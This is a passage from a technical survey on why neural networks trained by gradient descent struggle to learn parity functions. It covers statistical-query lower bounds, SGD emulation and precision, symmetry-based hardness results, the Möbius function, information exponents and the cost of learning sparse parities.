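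|---|---|---|
| 3 | 161,700 | 16 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 1.7 billion |
| 20 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 5.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| any number | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

For a fixed k, the dimension grows like nᵏ, which is polynomial in n. The bound therefore does not rule out efficient learning, but experiments show that the computation required still increases steeply with k. If k grows with n, however slowly, the dimension grows faster than any polynomial in n.

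Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, use a related measure, cross-predictability, for targets drawn at random from a distribution. It is the average squared correlation between two independent draws, and for parities over k random bits it is one over the SQ dimension. They expect it to be much larger for typical image labels. For example, the objects in a photograph correlate with whether the scene is outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue, and a random network's output already correlates a little with that.

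The dimension can be large for classes that look simple. A decision tree with n leaves can compute the parity of log₂ n bits, and the number of such parities grows faster than any polynomial. Blum, Furst and colleagues conclude that efficient statistical-query algorithms, including the well-known tree-building method ID3, cannot even weakly learn decision trees under uniform inputs.

A small statistical query dimension, however, guarantees only weak learning, meaning accuracy somewhat better than chance. Szörényi considers rules of the form "bit 1 is on, or an odd number of bits in a hidden subset of the others are on". Always predicting "true" is right 75 per cent of the time, so weak learning takes no queries. Getting close to 100 per cent requires finding the hidden subset, which takes more queries than any polynomial in n, the number of bits.

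### Correlational and general queries

A correlational query has the form y·b(x), so it returns only the correlation between the label y and a function b of the input x. With two possible labels and a known input distribution, this restriction does not weaken the learner, because any statistical query can be written as a(x) + y·b(x), and the learner can compute the average of a(x) without a query.

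With real-valued labels, general queries can be much stronger than correlational ones. Suppose the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers and the label is the product of three unknown coordinates. For each coordinate, the learner can query how often both the coordinate and the label are larger than 1 in absolute value. This happens more often for the three relevant coordinates, so n queries identify them. A correlational learner cannot make these queries, because they depend on the label's absolute value, which is not a linear function of the label. The products of different triples are uncorrelated, and there are about n³/6 triples, so at a fixed tolerance it needs on the order of n³ queries. This method doesn't help with parity because the label always has absolute value 1.

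Gradient descent on the squared loss makes only correlational queries because the label enters the gradient linearly, as Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Lower bounds for correlational queries therefore apply to it even where general queries would succeed. Zhao describes one such bound for targets that are themselves networks with one hidden layer of m units, on Gaussian inputs with d coordinates. To learn them, a correlational learner needs either on the order of d^(c log m) queries, for some constant c > 0, or a tolerance about as small as the inverse of that number. Because the bound covers only correlational queries, a loss whose gradient depends nonlinearly on the label might still do better on such targets.

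### What the bound covers, and what a network's design can change

Kearns's theorem does not depend on any unproved assumption about computation. The learner fails even with unlimited computation between queries, because the answers do not contain the information it needs. Results based on NP-hardness hold only if certain problems have no fast algorithm.

The theorem also does not depend on the network. The architecture, starting weights and loss determine which functions b the training procedure correlates with the labels, but the squared correlations of any such b with all the parities add up to at most 1. A designer can concentrate that total on a few subsets, and training will then find those subsets easily. Abbe and Sandon note that feeding the network every product of k input bits lets gradient descent learn parities over k bits when k is fixed, but this requires one input for each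 candidate subset. With k = 10 and n = 100, that would be about 17 trillion inputs. Furman and colleagues add that the hardness carries over to any class of models that can express the parities, so using a more expressive model does not avoid the problem.

Switching from gradient descent to another search method does not help either if that method still relies on approximate averages. According to *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques*, simulated annealing, local search and the standard iterative methods of convex optimisation are all statistical algorithms or have statistical counterparts. Exhaustive search over all 2ⁿ parities also fits the statistical query model, with one query per candidate to estimate its error, and it succeeds because it makes exponentially many queries.

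The theorem does not cover a single target known in advance, but such a target can still be hard if the starting weights are random. Abbe and Sandon observe that when the starting weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, all input positions are equivalent, so every subset of a given size is equally hard. If training fails to learn the parity of a random subset of 50 out of 100 bits, it also fails to learn the parity of the first 50. The argument does not show that the parity of all the bits is hard, because there is only one subset of that size.

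The bound also does not apply to a learner that works with the examples themselves, such as Gaussian elimination, which adds together up to n whole examples at a time. However, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman proved that queries about groups of up to O(log n) examples do not let a learner weakly learn any more classes than queries about single examples do.

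## Which kinds of gradient training the lower bound covers

Kearns's theorem covers learners that receive only approximate averages, but ordinary SGD computes each step from particular examples. A step on a single example can depend on every bit of that example, so the weights could in principle store it and combine it with others later, as Gaussian elimination does.

### SGD can run any efficient learning algorithm

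Abbe and Sandon proved in *On the universality of deep learning* (2020) that SGD can learn any class of functions that some algorithm learns in polynomial time from polynomially many examples. For each class, they construct a polynomial-size network with particular starting weights, from which SGD on one example at a time reaches nearly the same accuracy as that algorithm. Computing the starting weights takes polynomial time and does not require knowing which function in the class is the target. A single starting network works for every class that some algorithm learns within a fixed budget, such as n³ examples and n³ time per example.

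The network works as a computer that keeps its memory in its own weights. One part stores bits, and the other is a circuit that reads the memory and the current example and computes which bits SGD should change. The circuit can control these changes because, by the chain rule under the squared loss, the step for one weight is proportional to the product of three numbers: the error in the network's output, the value of the unit where the connection begins, and the rate at which the output changes with the input to the unit where it ends. If any of them is zero, the weight does not move. Abbe and Sandon design the circuit so that its own weights stay fixed while chosen memory weights move by a controlled amount. After the last example, the circuit uses the memory to predict the label of a new string.

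For parity, the network emulates Gaussian elimination. Examples that it already labels exactly right leave the weights unchanged, because the error is zero, but n linearly independent examples with label 1 are enough to determine the subset. The network needs about n² connections because storing n equations in n unknowns takes about n² bits, and its number of layers is proportional to log n. A theorem that Raz proved in 2016 implies that a network with far fewer than n²/log n connections, at polynomial precision, cannot learn parity by SGD in polynomial time, although a network that small can represent it.

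The number of weights that change at each step matters for the same reason. Abbe and Sandon note that SGD can learn parity while changing on the order of n weights per step, about enough to copy one string into memory. If each weight has on the order of log n bits and far fewer than n/log n weights change per step, SGD fails to learn parity even after 2^(n/24) steps.

Emulation breaks down when each step averages over all strings, because individual examples can then no longer be recovered from the update. For large n, Abbe and Sandon show that full gradient descent on a hidden parity cannot reach an accuracy of 1/2 + 2^(−n/10) in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps. This holds for any network of polynomial size and any starting weights, provided that the step size and the largest gradient entry are at most 2^(n/10) and that each step includes Gaussian noise with a variance of at least 2^(−n/10). Noise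 that small would be harmless in the labels, since Gaussian elimination could round it away. Emulation with single examples also tolerates noise, up to an error of 1/(n²T) in every weight at each of T steps, so full gradient descent is this sensitive to noise because of the averaging.

Abbe and Sandon see no practical reason to replace a learning algorithm with its emulation. But the theorem shows that any proof that SGD cannot learn parity must restrict the network, the starting weights or the way SGD runs.

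### Batch size and numerical precision

Practical training uses between one example and the whole population at each step. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out how far the emulation extends. In their model, the computer clips each entry of the gradient to between −1 and 1 and rounds it to a multiple of ρ. Whatever the batch size b, SGD on a suitable network can carry out any statistical-query algorithm. Whether it can do more depends on the size of ρ relative to b.

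If the batch size b is below 1/(8ρ), where ρ is the rounding step, SGD can emulate any learning algorithm that works from examples. Replacing one example can change the batch average by about 1/b, which is more than eight rounding steps, so the rounded average still contains information about single examples. The proof gives a procedure for recovering one complete random example from a series of these rounded averages.

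If b is well above log(n)/ρ², SGD is no stronger than a statistical-query learner. The sampling error of a batch average is about 1/√b, which is smaller than ρ, so the rounded average is a valid answer to a statistical query with a tolerance of about ρ. Kearns's bound therefore applies. It is not known what happens between these two limits.

| Bits of precision | SGD can emulate any learner at batch sizes below | SGD is no stronger than statistical queries at batch sizes well above |
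|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 66,000 × log n |
| 16 | 8,192 | 4.3 billion × log n |
| 24 | 2.1 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ × log n |

The emulation also works for gradient descent that uses the same m examples at every step, as long as ρ is below 1/(8m). It therefore does not require random batches, and the number of bits needed grows logarithmically with m.

A batch of 1,000 examples in single precision (24 bits) is far inside the range where emulation is possible. The comparison is rough because computers round relative to the size of each number, but it suggests that the statistical-query bound does not formally cover much ordinary SGD. Ordinary networks still fail to learn parity. Emulation requires a specially built network, so the explanation for these failures has to involve the usual initial weights.

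### From some hard parity to a given one

Kearns's theorem also leaves open which parity is hard, whereas a person training a network has one target in mind. Random starting weights close much of this gap, because reordering the input positions doesn't change the weights' distribution. Abbe and Boix-Adserà, in *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022), extended this argument from reordering the inputs to other symmetries.

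If the first-layer weights are drawn independently from one distribution, training is as likely to succeed on a target f as on f with its inputs reordered. If the distribution is also symmetric around zero, the same is true of f with the signs of some ±1 inputs flipped, and if it is Gaussian, of f with its input space rotated in any way. A method that learns f must then learn every transformed version of f. When those versions are nearly uncorrelated with each other, learning f is as hard as learning a large family of functions.

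Abbe and Boix-Adserà measure this with a quantity they call the alignment, C. For any fixed function h with mean square 1, take its squared correlation with a randomly transformed target and average over the transformations. C is the largest value that any h can achieve. They prove that after T steps of gradient descent with added noise, the probability of beating the trivial constant prediction by more than ε is at most

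ηR√(TC)/(2τ) + C/ε

where η is the step size, R the limit on the length of the network's gradient, and τ the spread of the noise. For the parity of the first 50 of 100 bits, C is one over the number of subsets of that size, or about 10⁻²⁹. Even with a trillion steps and ηR/τ equal to a million, the probability of lowering the loss by 0.01 is under 0.2 per cent.

The same theorem helps characterise which functions fully connected networks can weakly learn when their starting weights are independent and symmetrically distributed. On random ±1 inputs, the target must correlate noticeably with a parity over a fixed number of bits, or over all but a fixed number. Two-layer networks can weakly learn all such targets, so extra depth does not enlarge the set.

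Symmetry also yields a result for SGD on single examples without added gradient noise. The target is the sum of n random ±1 inputs modulo 8, with Gaussian noise in the labels. A fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights that learned this sum would also learn it after unknown sign flips. Let bᵢ = 1 where input i is −1 and aᵢ = 1 where its sign is flipped. The flipped sum is then

n − 2(a₁ + … + aₙ) − 2(b₁ + … + bₙ) + 4(a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ)

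Modulo 8, the last term is 4 if an odd number of the flipped positions have bᵢ = 1, and 0 otherwise. Learning the flipped sum therefore means learning a hidden parity from noisy labels, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. If they are right, SGD cannot learn the sum in polynomial time. SGD is a much more realistic method than the one covered by the noisy-descent theorem, but this result rests on an unproved assumption.

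### Starting weights and the parity of all the bits

The symmetry argument does not cover the parity of all the bits, even when sign flips are included, because sign flips can only reverse its overall sign. Yet Shoshani and Shamir remark that this parity is no easier to learn in practice than parities over fewer bits, and they prove a hardness result for every fixed parity over enough bits, including this one.

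The lower bound covers a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Gaussian starting weights and Gaussian noise added at each step. The loss is the negative average of the output times the label. For a parity of k bits, with k large enough, the loss after training is within e^(−k/18) of zero with probability close to 1. A network that always outputs zero would have a loss of exactly zero.

The proof uses the event that a hidden unit is active, meaning w·x + b is positive. The derivative of the loss with respect to b is the correlation between this event and the parity, up to a factor of the unit's output weight. Shoshani and Shamir show that for Gaussian w and b = 0, the mean square of this correlation is below 6e^(−k/4). With k = 101 relevant bits, its typical size is therefore below 0.00001.

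The result depends heavily on the distribution of the weights. If there are 101 bits and every weight is +1 or −1, the size of the correlation between the unit and the full parity is exactly the number of ways to choose 50 items from 100, divided by 2¹⁰¹, or about 0.04. This is thousands of times larger than with Gaussian weights. Neither random signs nor Gaussian weights are chosen using information about the target, but on this one parity random signs give training a usable gradient.

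A strong gradient at the start removes the reason for failure in the proof, but it doesn't guarantee success. Abbe and Boix-Adserà went further for a network with integer-valued starting weights and a bump-shaped function in place of ReLU. Shoshani and Shamir describe this result as weak learning of parity, with a reduction in the loss that shrinks only polynomially. The result explains why the characterisation above includes parities over all but a few bits.

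Two features limit how much Shoshani and Shamir's theorem explains about real training. The noise at each step has the same spread as the starting weights, so it is far from small. The theorem's constants are also large. With 10,000 inputs, 10,000 hidden units, a noise spread of 0.01 and a million steps, the theorem applies only to parities over about 1,800 bits or more, whereas in experiments training becomes difficult at around 30.

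### The Möbius function

Researchers can also use symmetry to prove that a single function is hard to learn, even one that was not designed to be hard, such as the Möbius function. This function is 0 for whole numbers divisible by a square larger than 1, such as 12. For other whole numbers, it is +1 if the number of prime factors is even, as with 6, and −1 if it is odd, as with 30. Number theorists have long expected its values to behave like a random sequence.

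*On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function* (Pozdnyakov, 2026) considers fully connected networks of any depth and width, with Gaussian starting weights, trained by noisy gradient descent with polynomial limits on steps and precision. The network receives either a number's digits in a fixed prime base or its remainders after division by many primes, with each digit or remainder encoded as a point on a circle (+1 or −1 for binary digits). Pozdnyakov proves that the network's probability of improving on the constant prediction 0 by more than a polynomially small margin falls faster than any inverse polynomial in the number of inputs.

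For binary digits, the relevant symmetry is sign flipping, and the alignment is the largest squared correlation between the target and any parity of the digits. A parity has a correlation of 1 with itself, so this symmetry gives no bound for parities. The Möbius function has at most a small correlation with any parity. For remainders, the corresponding fact follows from a theorem Davenport proved in 1937. For digits, Pozdnyakov extends work by Green and Bourgain to every prime base.

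The theorem describes what happens as inputs become very long. For d binary digits, the bound on the largest correlation is 2 to the power −d^(1/10), which is still one third at 100 digits. Pozdnyakov did not try to improve the exponent. Experiments by Lowry-Duda suggest that the Möbius function is also hard to learn at practical input sizes. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, learned from remainders to predict with some success whether the function is zero, but struggled to beat guessing on its actual value. Divisibility by small primes carries information about the zeros but apparently little about the signs.

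A successful learner would have to encode the numbers differently, break the rotational symmetry, or use a training method the theorem doesn't cover. A transformer that learns its own encoding of digits and trains by SGD does all three. Pozdnyakov conjectures that it would still fail.

### Plain SGD as a random walk

Most of these hardness proofs add noise to the gradient. In plain SGD, the only noise is the difference between the gradient on the current example and the population gradient, which averages to zero, depends on the data and changes during training. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) lists problems on which statistical-query bounds are too pessimistic about standard methods, including estimating the mean of a matrix from noisy samples. It derives bounds for plain SGD that processes one example at a time, without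 using statistical queries.

The targets depend on the d input numbers only through a few hidden directions. For a single direction u, the target is some function of u·x. The network can have any architecture whose first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix. To learn anything, it has to turn its first-layer weights towards u. In d dimensions, a random vector has a cosine of about 1/√d with any fixed direction, which is 0.01 for d = 10,000.

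With one hidden unit, the gradient on an example is a number a times the input x. After T steps the weights are

w₀ − η(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_T x_T)

If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians and the numbers a₁, a₂, … are constant, this sum is a random walk with no preferred direction. After T steps, its length grows like √(Td) and its component along u grows like √T, so the cosine of the angle between the sum and u stays at about 1/√d however long training runs.

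In real training, each a depends on the current input and on everything that came before. Barzilai and Shamir prove that the picture still roughly holds under two conditions. The population gradient must be small, and rare, very large gradients must not dominate the steps. The second condition requires that a ratio they call the gradient condition number not grow much with d. This ratio is the largest possible squared gradient with respect to the first layer's outputs, divided by the average squared gradient in the least active direction. They prove that it stays bounded for the two-layer networks in their main examples and argue that this is plausible for deeper ones.

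A simple estimate shows how long the walk lasts. Suppose the population gradient has length ψ and a is typically around 1. After T steps, the signal has moved the weights by at most about ηψT, while the noise has given them a length of about η√(Td). The signal's contribution to the cosine is the ratio of the two, ψ√T/√d, which matches the 1/√d that was there by chance only when T reaches 1/ψ². The general theorem has this form, with extra factors for the width, the number of hidden directions and logarithms. It assumes that inputs rarely take extreme values, starting weights are independent with variance 1/d, gradients are bounded and the step size is small, roughly below 1/√d.

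The first application is to periodic targets, the continuous relatives of parity. The target is sin(u·x), where u has length √d, the inputs are standard Gaussians and the loss is again the negative average of output times label. The network adds up its hidden units with fixed output weights. At any step size up to 1/d, the loss stays exponentially close to its starting value for at least e^(d^(1/3)) steps, with probability close to 1. This holds even if the hidden units are sine functions, so that one unit could match the target exactly. The guarantee requires d to be above some constant, and it covers only about 22,000 steps at d = 1,000 but more than 10⁴³ at d = 1,000,000.

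For targets that depend on a direction u of fixed length, here 1, how hard the target is to learn depends on its information exponent. Let z be the component of a Gaussian input along u. The Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, one of each degree, are uncorrelated with each other under this distribution. The information exponent k is the lowest degree, starting from 1, whose Hermite polynomial has a non-zero correlation with the target. The target z has exponent 1, and z² has exponent 2.

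The bounded function z²e^(−z²) is a less obvious case, with information exponent 4. It is symmetric, so its correlation with every odd-degree Hermite polynomial is zero. Its degree-2 correlation is proportional to the average of z⁴ − z² under a Gaussian with variance 1/3, which is 3 × (1/3)² − 1/3 = 0. The first nonzero correlation is at degree 4.

When the weights have a cosine of r with u, the population gradient is at most about r^(k−1). At a random start r is about 1/√d, so ψ is about d^(−(k−1)/2) and 1/ψ² is d^(k−1). Barzilai and Shamir prove that, up to constants and logarithms, SGD needs at least d^(k−1) steps when k is 2 or more, and a separate argument gives about d steps for k = 1. With d = 1,000, the bound is around a thousand steps at k = 2 and a billion at k = 4. Ben Arous and colleagues had earlier found the same rate, but for SGD that keeps its weights on a sphere and takes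 much smaller steps.

The bound extends to targets with several hidden directions. A product of k bounded, smooth, mean-zero functions, each depending on a different one of k perpendicular directions, has information exponent k, so learning it takes about d^(k−1) steps. For deep networks, this extension assumes that d is much larger than the first layer's width and that the gradient condition number stays moderate.

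The information exponent depends on whether a correlation is zero, not on how small it is. The periodic target has exponent 1 because it has some correlation with z, but that correlation is √d × e^(−d/2), or about 2 × 10⁻²¹ at d = 100, which is far too small for SGD to use. The exponent also describes only a single pass over fresh examples with this particular loss. Methods that transform the labels first or use the same batch more than once can do better, and practical training normally reuses data.

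The table collects the results. "Noisy" means that the proof adds random noise to each step.

| Training method | Starting weights | Target | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, one example per step (Abbe and Sandon) | Specially built | Any efficiently learnable class, including parity | Learns in polynomial time |
| Noisy full gradient descent (Abbe and Sandon) | Any | Hidden random parity | Fails for 2^(n/10) steps |
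| SGD, batch below 1/(8ρ) (Abbe and colleagues) | Specially built | Any efficiently learnable class | Learns in polynomial time |
| SGD, batch well above log(n)/ρ² (Abbe and colleagues) | Any | Hidden random parity | Fails, like any efficient statistical-query learner |
| Noisy gradient descent (Abbe and Boix-Adserà) | Independent, same distribution | One fixed parity over about half the bits | Fails in polynomial time |
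| SGD, one example per step (Abbe and Boix-Adserà) | Gaussian | Sum of inputs modulo 8, noisy labels | Fails if learning parity from noisy labels is hard |
| Noisy gradient descent, one hidden ReLU layer (Shoshani and Shamir) | Gaussian | Any fixed parity over enough bits, including all of them | Needs a number of steps exponential in the number of relevant bits |
| Noisy gradient descent, bump-shaped units (Abbe and Boix-Adserà) | Integer-valued | Parity of all the bits | Learns weakly |
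| Noisy gradient descent (Pozdnyakov) | Gaussian | Möbius function, from digits or remainders | Fails in polynomial time |
| Plain SGD, two layers (Barzilai and Shamir) | Gaussian | sin(u·x) with u of length √d | Fails for e^(d^(1/3)) steps |
| Plain SGD, two layers (Barzilai and Shamir) | Gaussian | Bounded function of one direction, information exponent k | Needs about d^(k−1) steps, or d if k = 1 |

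## Sparse parity and the cost of finding a few relevant bits

Ordinary training fails on unrestricted parity at around 30 bits. It can succeed when the label depends on only a few bits, but the computation required grows roughly as nᵏ, where n is the number of bits and k is the number that matter. If three of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible subsets, compared with about 10¹⁵ for unrestricted parity. Twenty-five random examples with correct labels are almost always enough to identify the right subset, and a computer can check all 19,600 against them in a fraction of a second.

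Sparsity also leaves more information in the gradient, because the bound on the signal depends on the number of candidate parities. For 50 bits, the typical signal is at most 1/140 of the gradient's overall scale if three bits are relevant, and at most about one part in 30 million if any number of bits can be relevant. A batch of about 20,000 examples reduces the noise to the 1/140 level. The batch size needed still grows quickly with the number of relevant bits, k, because the number of candidates rises to 230,300 for four relevant bits and about 10 billion for ten.

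### Training on small sparse parities

An upper bound on the signal does not show that training can use it. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested whether it can in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. Their inputs had 10, 20 or 30 random bits, of which two, three or four were relevant, and they used fresh examples at every training step.

Six of their fifteen main designs had one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units, each applying either ReLU or the function zᵏ to its weighted sum z. Eight had a single unit with a zigzag, sine or polynomial function, which is enough to represent a parity, and the last multiplied k weighted sums together. They also tried a small Transformer, and combined these designs with batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three kinds of random starting weights and three loss functions. For nearly every combination, at least five of 25 runs reached 100 per cent accuracy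 within 100,000 steps at one or more of four step sizes. The exceptions were the Transformer and networks with only k hidden units (the fewest that can represent the parity), which needed batches of at least 16.

On these small problems, the number of steps fitted n^(αk), where the constant α depended on the network. Training time depended on k even though nothing in the networks or their starting weights favoured functions of a few bits. A finer set of runs, with up to 40 bits and eight relevant ones, showed the same pattern at first, but the exponent rose for larger n. The nᵏ scaling therefore did not continue indefinitely with a constant step size.

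In most runs, the error stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then fell abruptly. Barak and colleagues plotted the weights of a network with ten hidden units and of a single sine unit, and found that the weights on the relevant bits grew steadily while the loss was flat. The loss began to fall only once these weights were larger than all the others. The largest change in any weight since the start of training also distinguished these runs from training on random labels well before the accuracy did.

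### How the signal accumulates

The relevant weights grow because their gradients are slightly larger than those of the other weights. The difference is easiest to calculate for one ReLU unit with no bias and a starting weight of 1 on every input. Suppose there are 51 inputs, each +1 or −1, and the label y is the product of four of them. The loss is the negative average of output times label.

1. The slope of ReLU is 1 when its input is positive and 0 when it is negative. With these weights, the slope is 1 exactly when most of the inputs are +1.
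2. The gradient for the weight on input xᵢ is therefore, up to sign, the average of y·xᵢ over all strings, with strings that have a majority of −1s counted as zero.
3. If xᵢ is relevant, it appears twice in y·xᵢ and cancels, which leaves the product of the other three relevant inputs. If xᵢ is irrelevant, y·xᵢ is a product of five inputs.
4. Whether most inputs are +1 depends a little on the product of any three of them and much less on the product of any five. The gradient is about 0.00115 in size for a relevant weight and 0.00007 for an irrelevant one.

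Barak and colleagues call a difference of this kind a Fourier gap. For this unit, the gap is about n^(−(k−1)/2) when k is even, so on the order of n^(k−1) examples are enough to detect it. The gap is zero when k is odd, because the majority has zero correlation with the product of an even number of inputs. Adding a constant inside the unit breaks this symmetry and restores the gap.

Each example also adds noise, since y·xᵢ is +1 or −1 on any string that counts. The noise has a typical size of about 0.7 per example, hundreds of times the signal. But signal adds up in proportion to the number of examples, and noise only in proportion to its square root. If the weights barely move, so that the gradient stays as it was at the start, the totals for the 51-bit example are as follows, in multiples of the step size:

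| Examples | Signal, relevant weight | Signal, irrelevant weight | Typical noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.07 | 22 |
| 100,000 | 115 | 7 | 224 |
| 10 million | 11,500 | 730 | 2,200 |

After 100,000 examples, the signal is half the size of the noise. After 10 million, the four relevant weights stand out clearly from the other 47.

In real training the weights move, which can help or hurt. Barak and colleagues measured the gap along the path of a single sine unit and found that it grew during training. They suspect that this movement also causes the worse scaling at larger n, because later examples give the gradient at different weights from earlier ones. Their theorem for ReLU networks avoids the problem by using batches of about nᵏ examples, large enough to reveal the relevant positions in a single step. It requires starting weights of +1 or −1 and an even k. Training also worked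 with other starting weights and with batches of one example, which the theorem does not cover.

For a more specialised network, they could prove that a plateau occurs. This network splits the inputs into k equal blocks, each containing one relevant bit, takes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the k sums. The population gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight. For each relevant weight, it is the product of the other relevant weights, so each grows faster as the others grow. With three blocks and all weights starting at 1, a relevant weight v grows at the rate v², so it equals 1/(1 − t) at time t and becomes infinite at t = 1.

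Accuracy depends on how v compares with the combined effect of the irrelevant inputs in its block, which is about the square root of the block's size. With three blocks of 1,000 inputs, the error stays above 49 per cent until v reaches about 11, nine tenths of the way through training (t = 0.91), and then falls to zero. The loss is flat until then because accuracy responds to v only when v is already large. In wide networks with the function zᵏ and large batches, however, the error fell steadily from the start.

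### Guessing or directed search

Barak and colleagues give several reasons to think that SGD is not guessing at random, even though random guessing would also produce a long plateau followed by sudden success, and guessing subsets of size k also takes about nᵏ attempts.

In a million runs, none succeeded near the start. If each step were an independent guess, about one run in a hundred would finish within the first hundredth of the average time. The finishing time also varied a lot between runs with different starting weights, but little between runs that shared starting weights and saw different examples. With independent guessing, it would depend on chance during training.

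Researchers trained networks of up to three million units to find three relevant bits out of 30, 40 or 50. Beyond a moderate width, adding units no longer reduced the number of steps, although wide networks had fewer very slow runs. If the networks were guessing, more width should have sped up the search, since each hidden unit could try a different subset. The plateau is what one would expect if every unit has to accumulate the same weak signal over time.

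The search is directed, but the direction is too faint to see in any one step. That direction also has to come from the population gradient, or something close to it. With much more training, networks with 100 ReLU units found three relevant bits out of 50 even when 49 per cent of the labels were wrong. Detecting the signal through that much noise takes about 2,500 times as many examples as it would with correct labels. Gaussian elimination fails when labels are wrong, so the networks are not using it.

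Gradient descent can also find the relevant bits by training several layers together. A single hidden layer with the activation function z² can only represent products of two inputs, so its gradient contains no information about a product of four when the layer is trained alone. When two such layers are trained together, the second gives the first a usable gradient. Barak and colleagues trained a network of this kind with only two units in the first layer and one in the second, and all ten runs learned products of four bits out of as many as 30 within 20,000 steps.

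### Reaching the statistical-query bound

At a fixed tolerance, a statistical query algorithm needs at least on the order of nᵏ queries to learn a parity of k out of n bits. In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) calculate that the first theorem for ReLU networks required about n^(k+1) examples and n^(k+2) queries. They reduced these to about n^(k−1) and nᵏ, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend only on k. For three relevant bits out of 50, this cuts the number of examples from around 6 million to 2,500, before constants.

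The training method is sign SGD, which moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss. It skips this update for weights whose gradient is below a threshold. Each step also shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction η (weight decay). The network has one hidden layer with activation function zᵏ. Its first-layer weights start at +1 or −1, and its output weights are fixed at +1 or −1.

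With the function zᵏ, the population gradient is exactly zero for irrelevant weights, so these decay. In about half the units, the output weight equals the product of the starting signs of the unit's relevant weights. In these units, weight decay shrinks the magnitude of each relevant weight from 1 to 1 − η at each step and the gradient adds η back, so it stays at 1. In the other units, the gradient pushes the relevant weights towards zero, so they decay too. With η = 0.1, the decaying weights are below 1 per cent of their starting size after 44 steps, leaving a network that computes the parity.

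The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of n, and most of the computation comes from the size of the batch. The gradient for a relevant weight does not shrink as n grows, but the noise from a single example grows like n^((k−1)/2). A batch of about n^(k−1) examples is therefore enough for the thresholded signs to be right every time.

Kou and colleagues show that a form of gradient training can reach the limit, but they built the method for this problem. The exponent in zᵏ and the threshold both depend on k, so whoever sets up the training has to know how many bits are relevant. Sign SGD also treats each input separately, and Kou and colleagues note that it could do worse if the relevant features were mixtures of inputs. Their experiments were small. Average test accuracy was 99.7 per cent with two relevant bits out of 8, 97.8 per cent with three out of 16, and 96.9 per cent with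 four out of 20.

### Trading data, width, time and luck

A learner can meet the bound in different ways. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, restate it as a limit on the product of several resources. In their version, each gradient entry has a tolerance of τ, which corresponds to roughly 1/τ² examples. For a training run to have a probability δ of learning every parity of k bits,

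(number of weights) × (number of steps) × 1/τ² must exceed δ/2 × (number of subsets of size k)

With ten relevant bits out of 100, there are 1.7 × 10¹³ possible subsets, and reliable success requires the product of weights, steps and examples averaged per gradient to be at least about 9 × 10¹². A network with a million weights trained for a thousand steps would therefore need gradients as precise as an average over about 9,000 examples. Accepting a one-in-a-thousand chance of success lowers the requirement by a factor of about a thousand. For three relevant bits out of 50, the requirement is only 9,800, which a network with 10,000 weights meets in a single step, so the bound barely constrains problems that small.

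Exhaustive search can trade one resource for another, for instance by checking candidates in parallel. Edelman and colleagues showed that networks can similarly trade width for examples if each hidden unit starts with only s non-zero weights, chosen at random. A unit that reads few inputs gets a stronger signal if they include the relevant ones, because fewer irrelevant inputs obscure it. Such units are rare, so the network must be wide enough to contain some. When s is larger than k, the theorem uses a width of about (n/s)ᵏ and about n²(s/k)^(k−1) examples. With three relevant bits, halving s multiplies the width by eight and cuts the number of examples to a quarter.

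Width therefore acts as a parallel search here, although Barak and colleagues did not find this effect. Their units started with weights on every input, so adding units did not make an unusually strong signal more likely. They also counted training steps and used an unlimited supply of fresh examples. Edelman and colleagues limited the number of examples, trained 50 networks at each combination of width and data set size, and found that wider networks succeeded with fewer examples. Combining wide layers with sparse starting weights also helped on 16 classification tasks with tabular data, where it sometimes beat well-tuned random forests, a standard method for such data.

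If the first layer stays near its starting weights and training only adjusts how the network combines its units, learning a sparse parity takes on the order of nᵏ examples at any width. With a limited data set, a network can memorise the examples before it finds the rule. Barak and colleagues saw this in networks of 100 ReLU units at intermediate data set sizes, where the training error reached zero long before the test error fell. Weight decay let training succeed with fewer examples, but too much of it prevented the network from learning at all.

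Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) argue in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* that width should be measured by how many different functions the hidden layer contains, rather than by its number of units. They define this effective width as the smallest number of functions whose weighted sums come close to every unit's output. For example, if every starting weight is +1 or −1, all units without an added constant have gradients of the same sizes, and a thousand of them count as one in the version that ignores signs.

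For sparse parity, Singh and colleagues prove that the effective width a learner needs at the start is about n^(k−1)τ², up to logarithms and factors that depend on k. The result is for one-hidden-layer networks and for learners that leave the first layer unchanged when every reported gradient entry is zero. If N examples give a precision of τ² ≈ 1/N, then

examples × effective width ≈ n^(k−1)

With three relevant bits out of 100, the product of effective width and number of examples is around 10,000. Ignoring constants, an effective width of 10 would require 1,000 examples, and a width of 100 would require 100. Once the relevant bits are known, a few units are enough to represent the parity, so learning it can take a far wider network than representing it.

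Replacing precision with more examples assumes that the weights hardly move while the evidence accumulates. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary SGD may make poorer use of its examples. They tested the prediction on inputs of n = 5, 7, 9 and 11 bits, three of them relevant. The effective width, summed over all training steps until the network succeeded, grew roughly as n². This is consistent with the theory, but n² increases only about fivefold over this range, so nearby exponents are hard to rule out. With 10 bits, more effective width kept speeding up the fit to the training examples, but beyond a certain point it no longer reduced the time to reach good test accuracy.

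### Noisy labels, shortcuts and the choice of network

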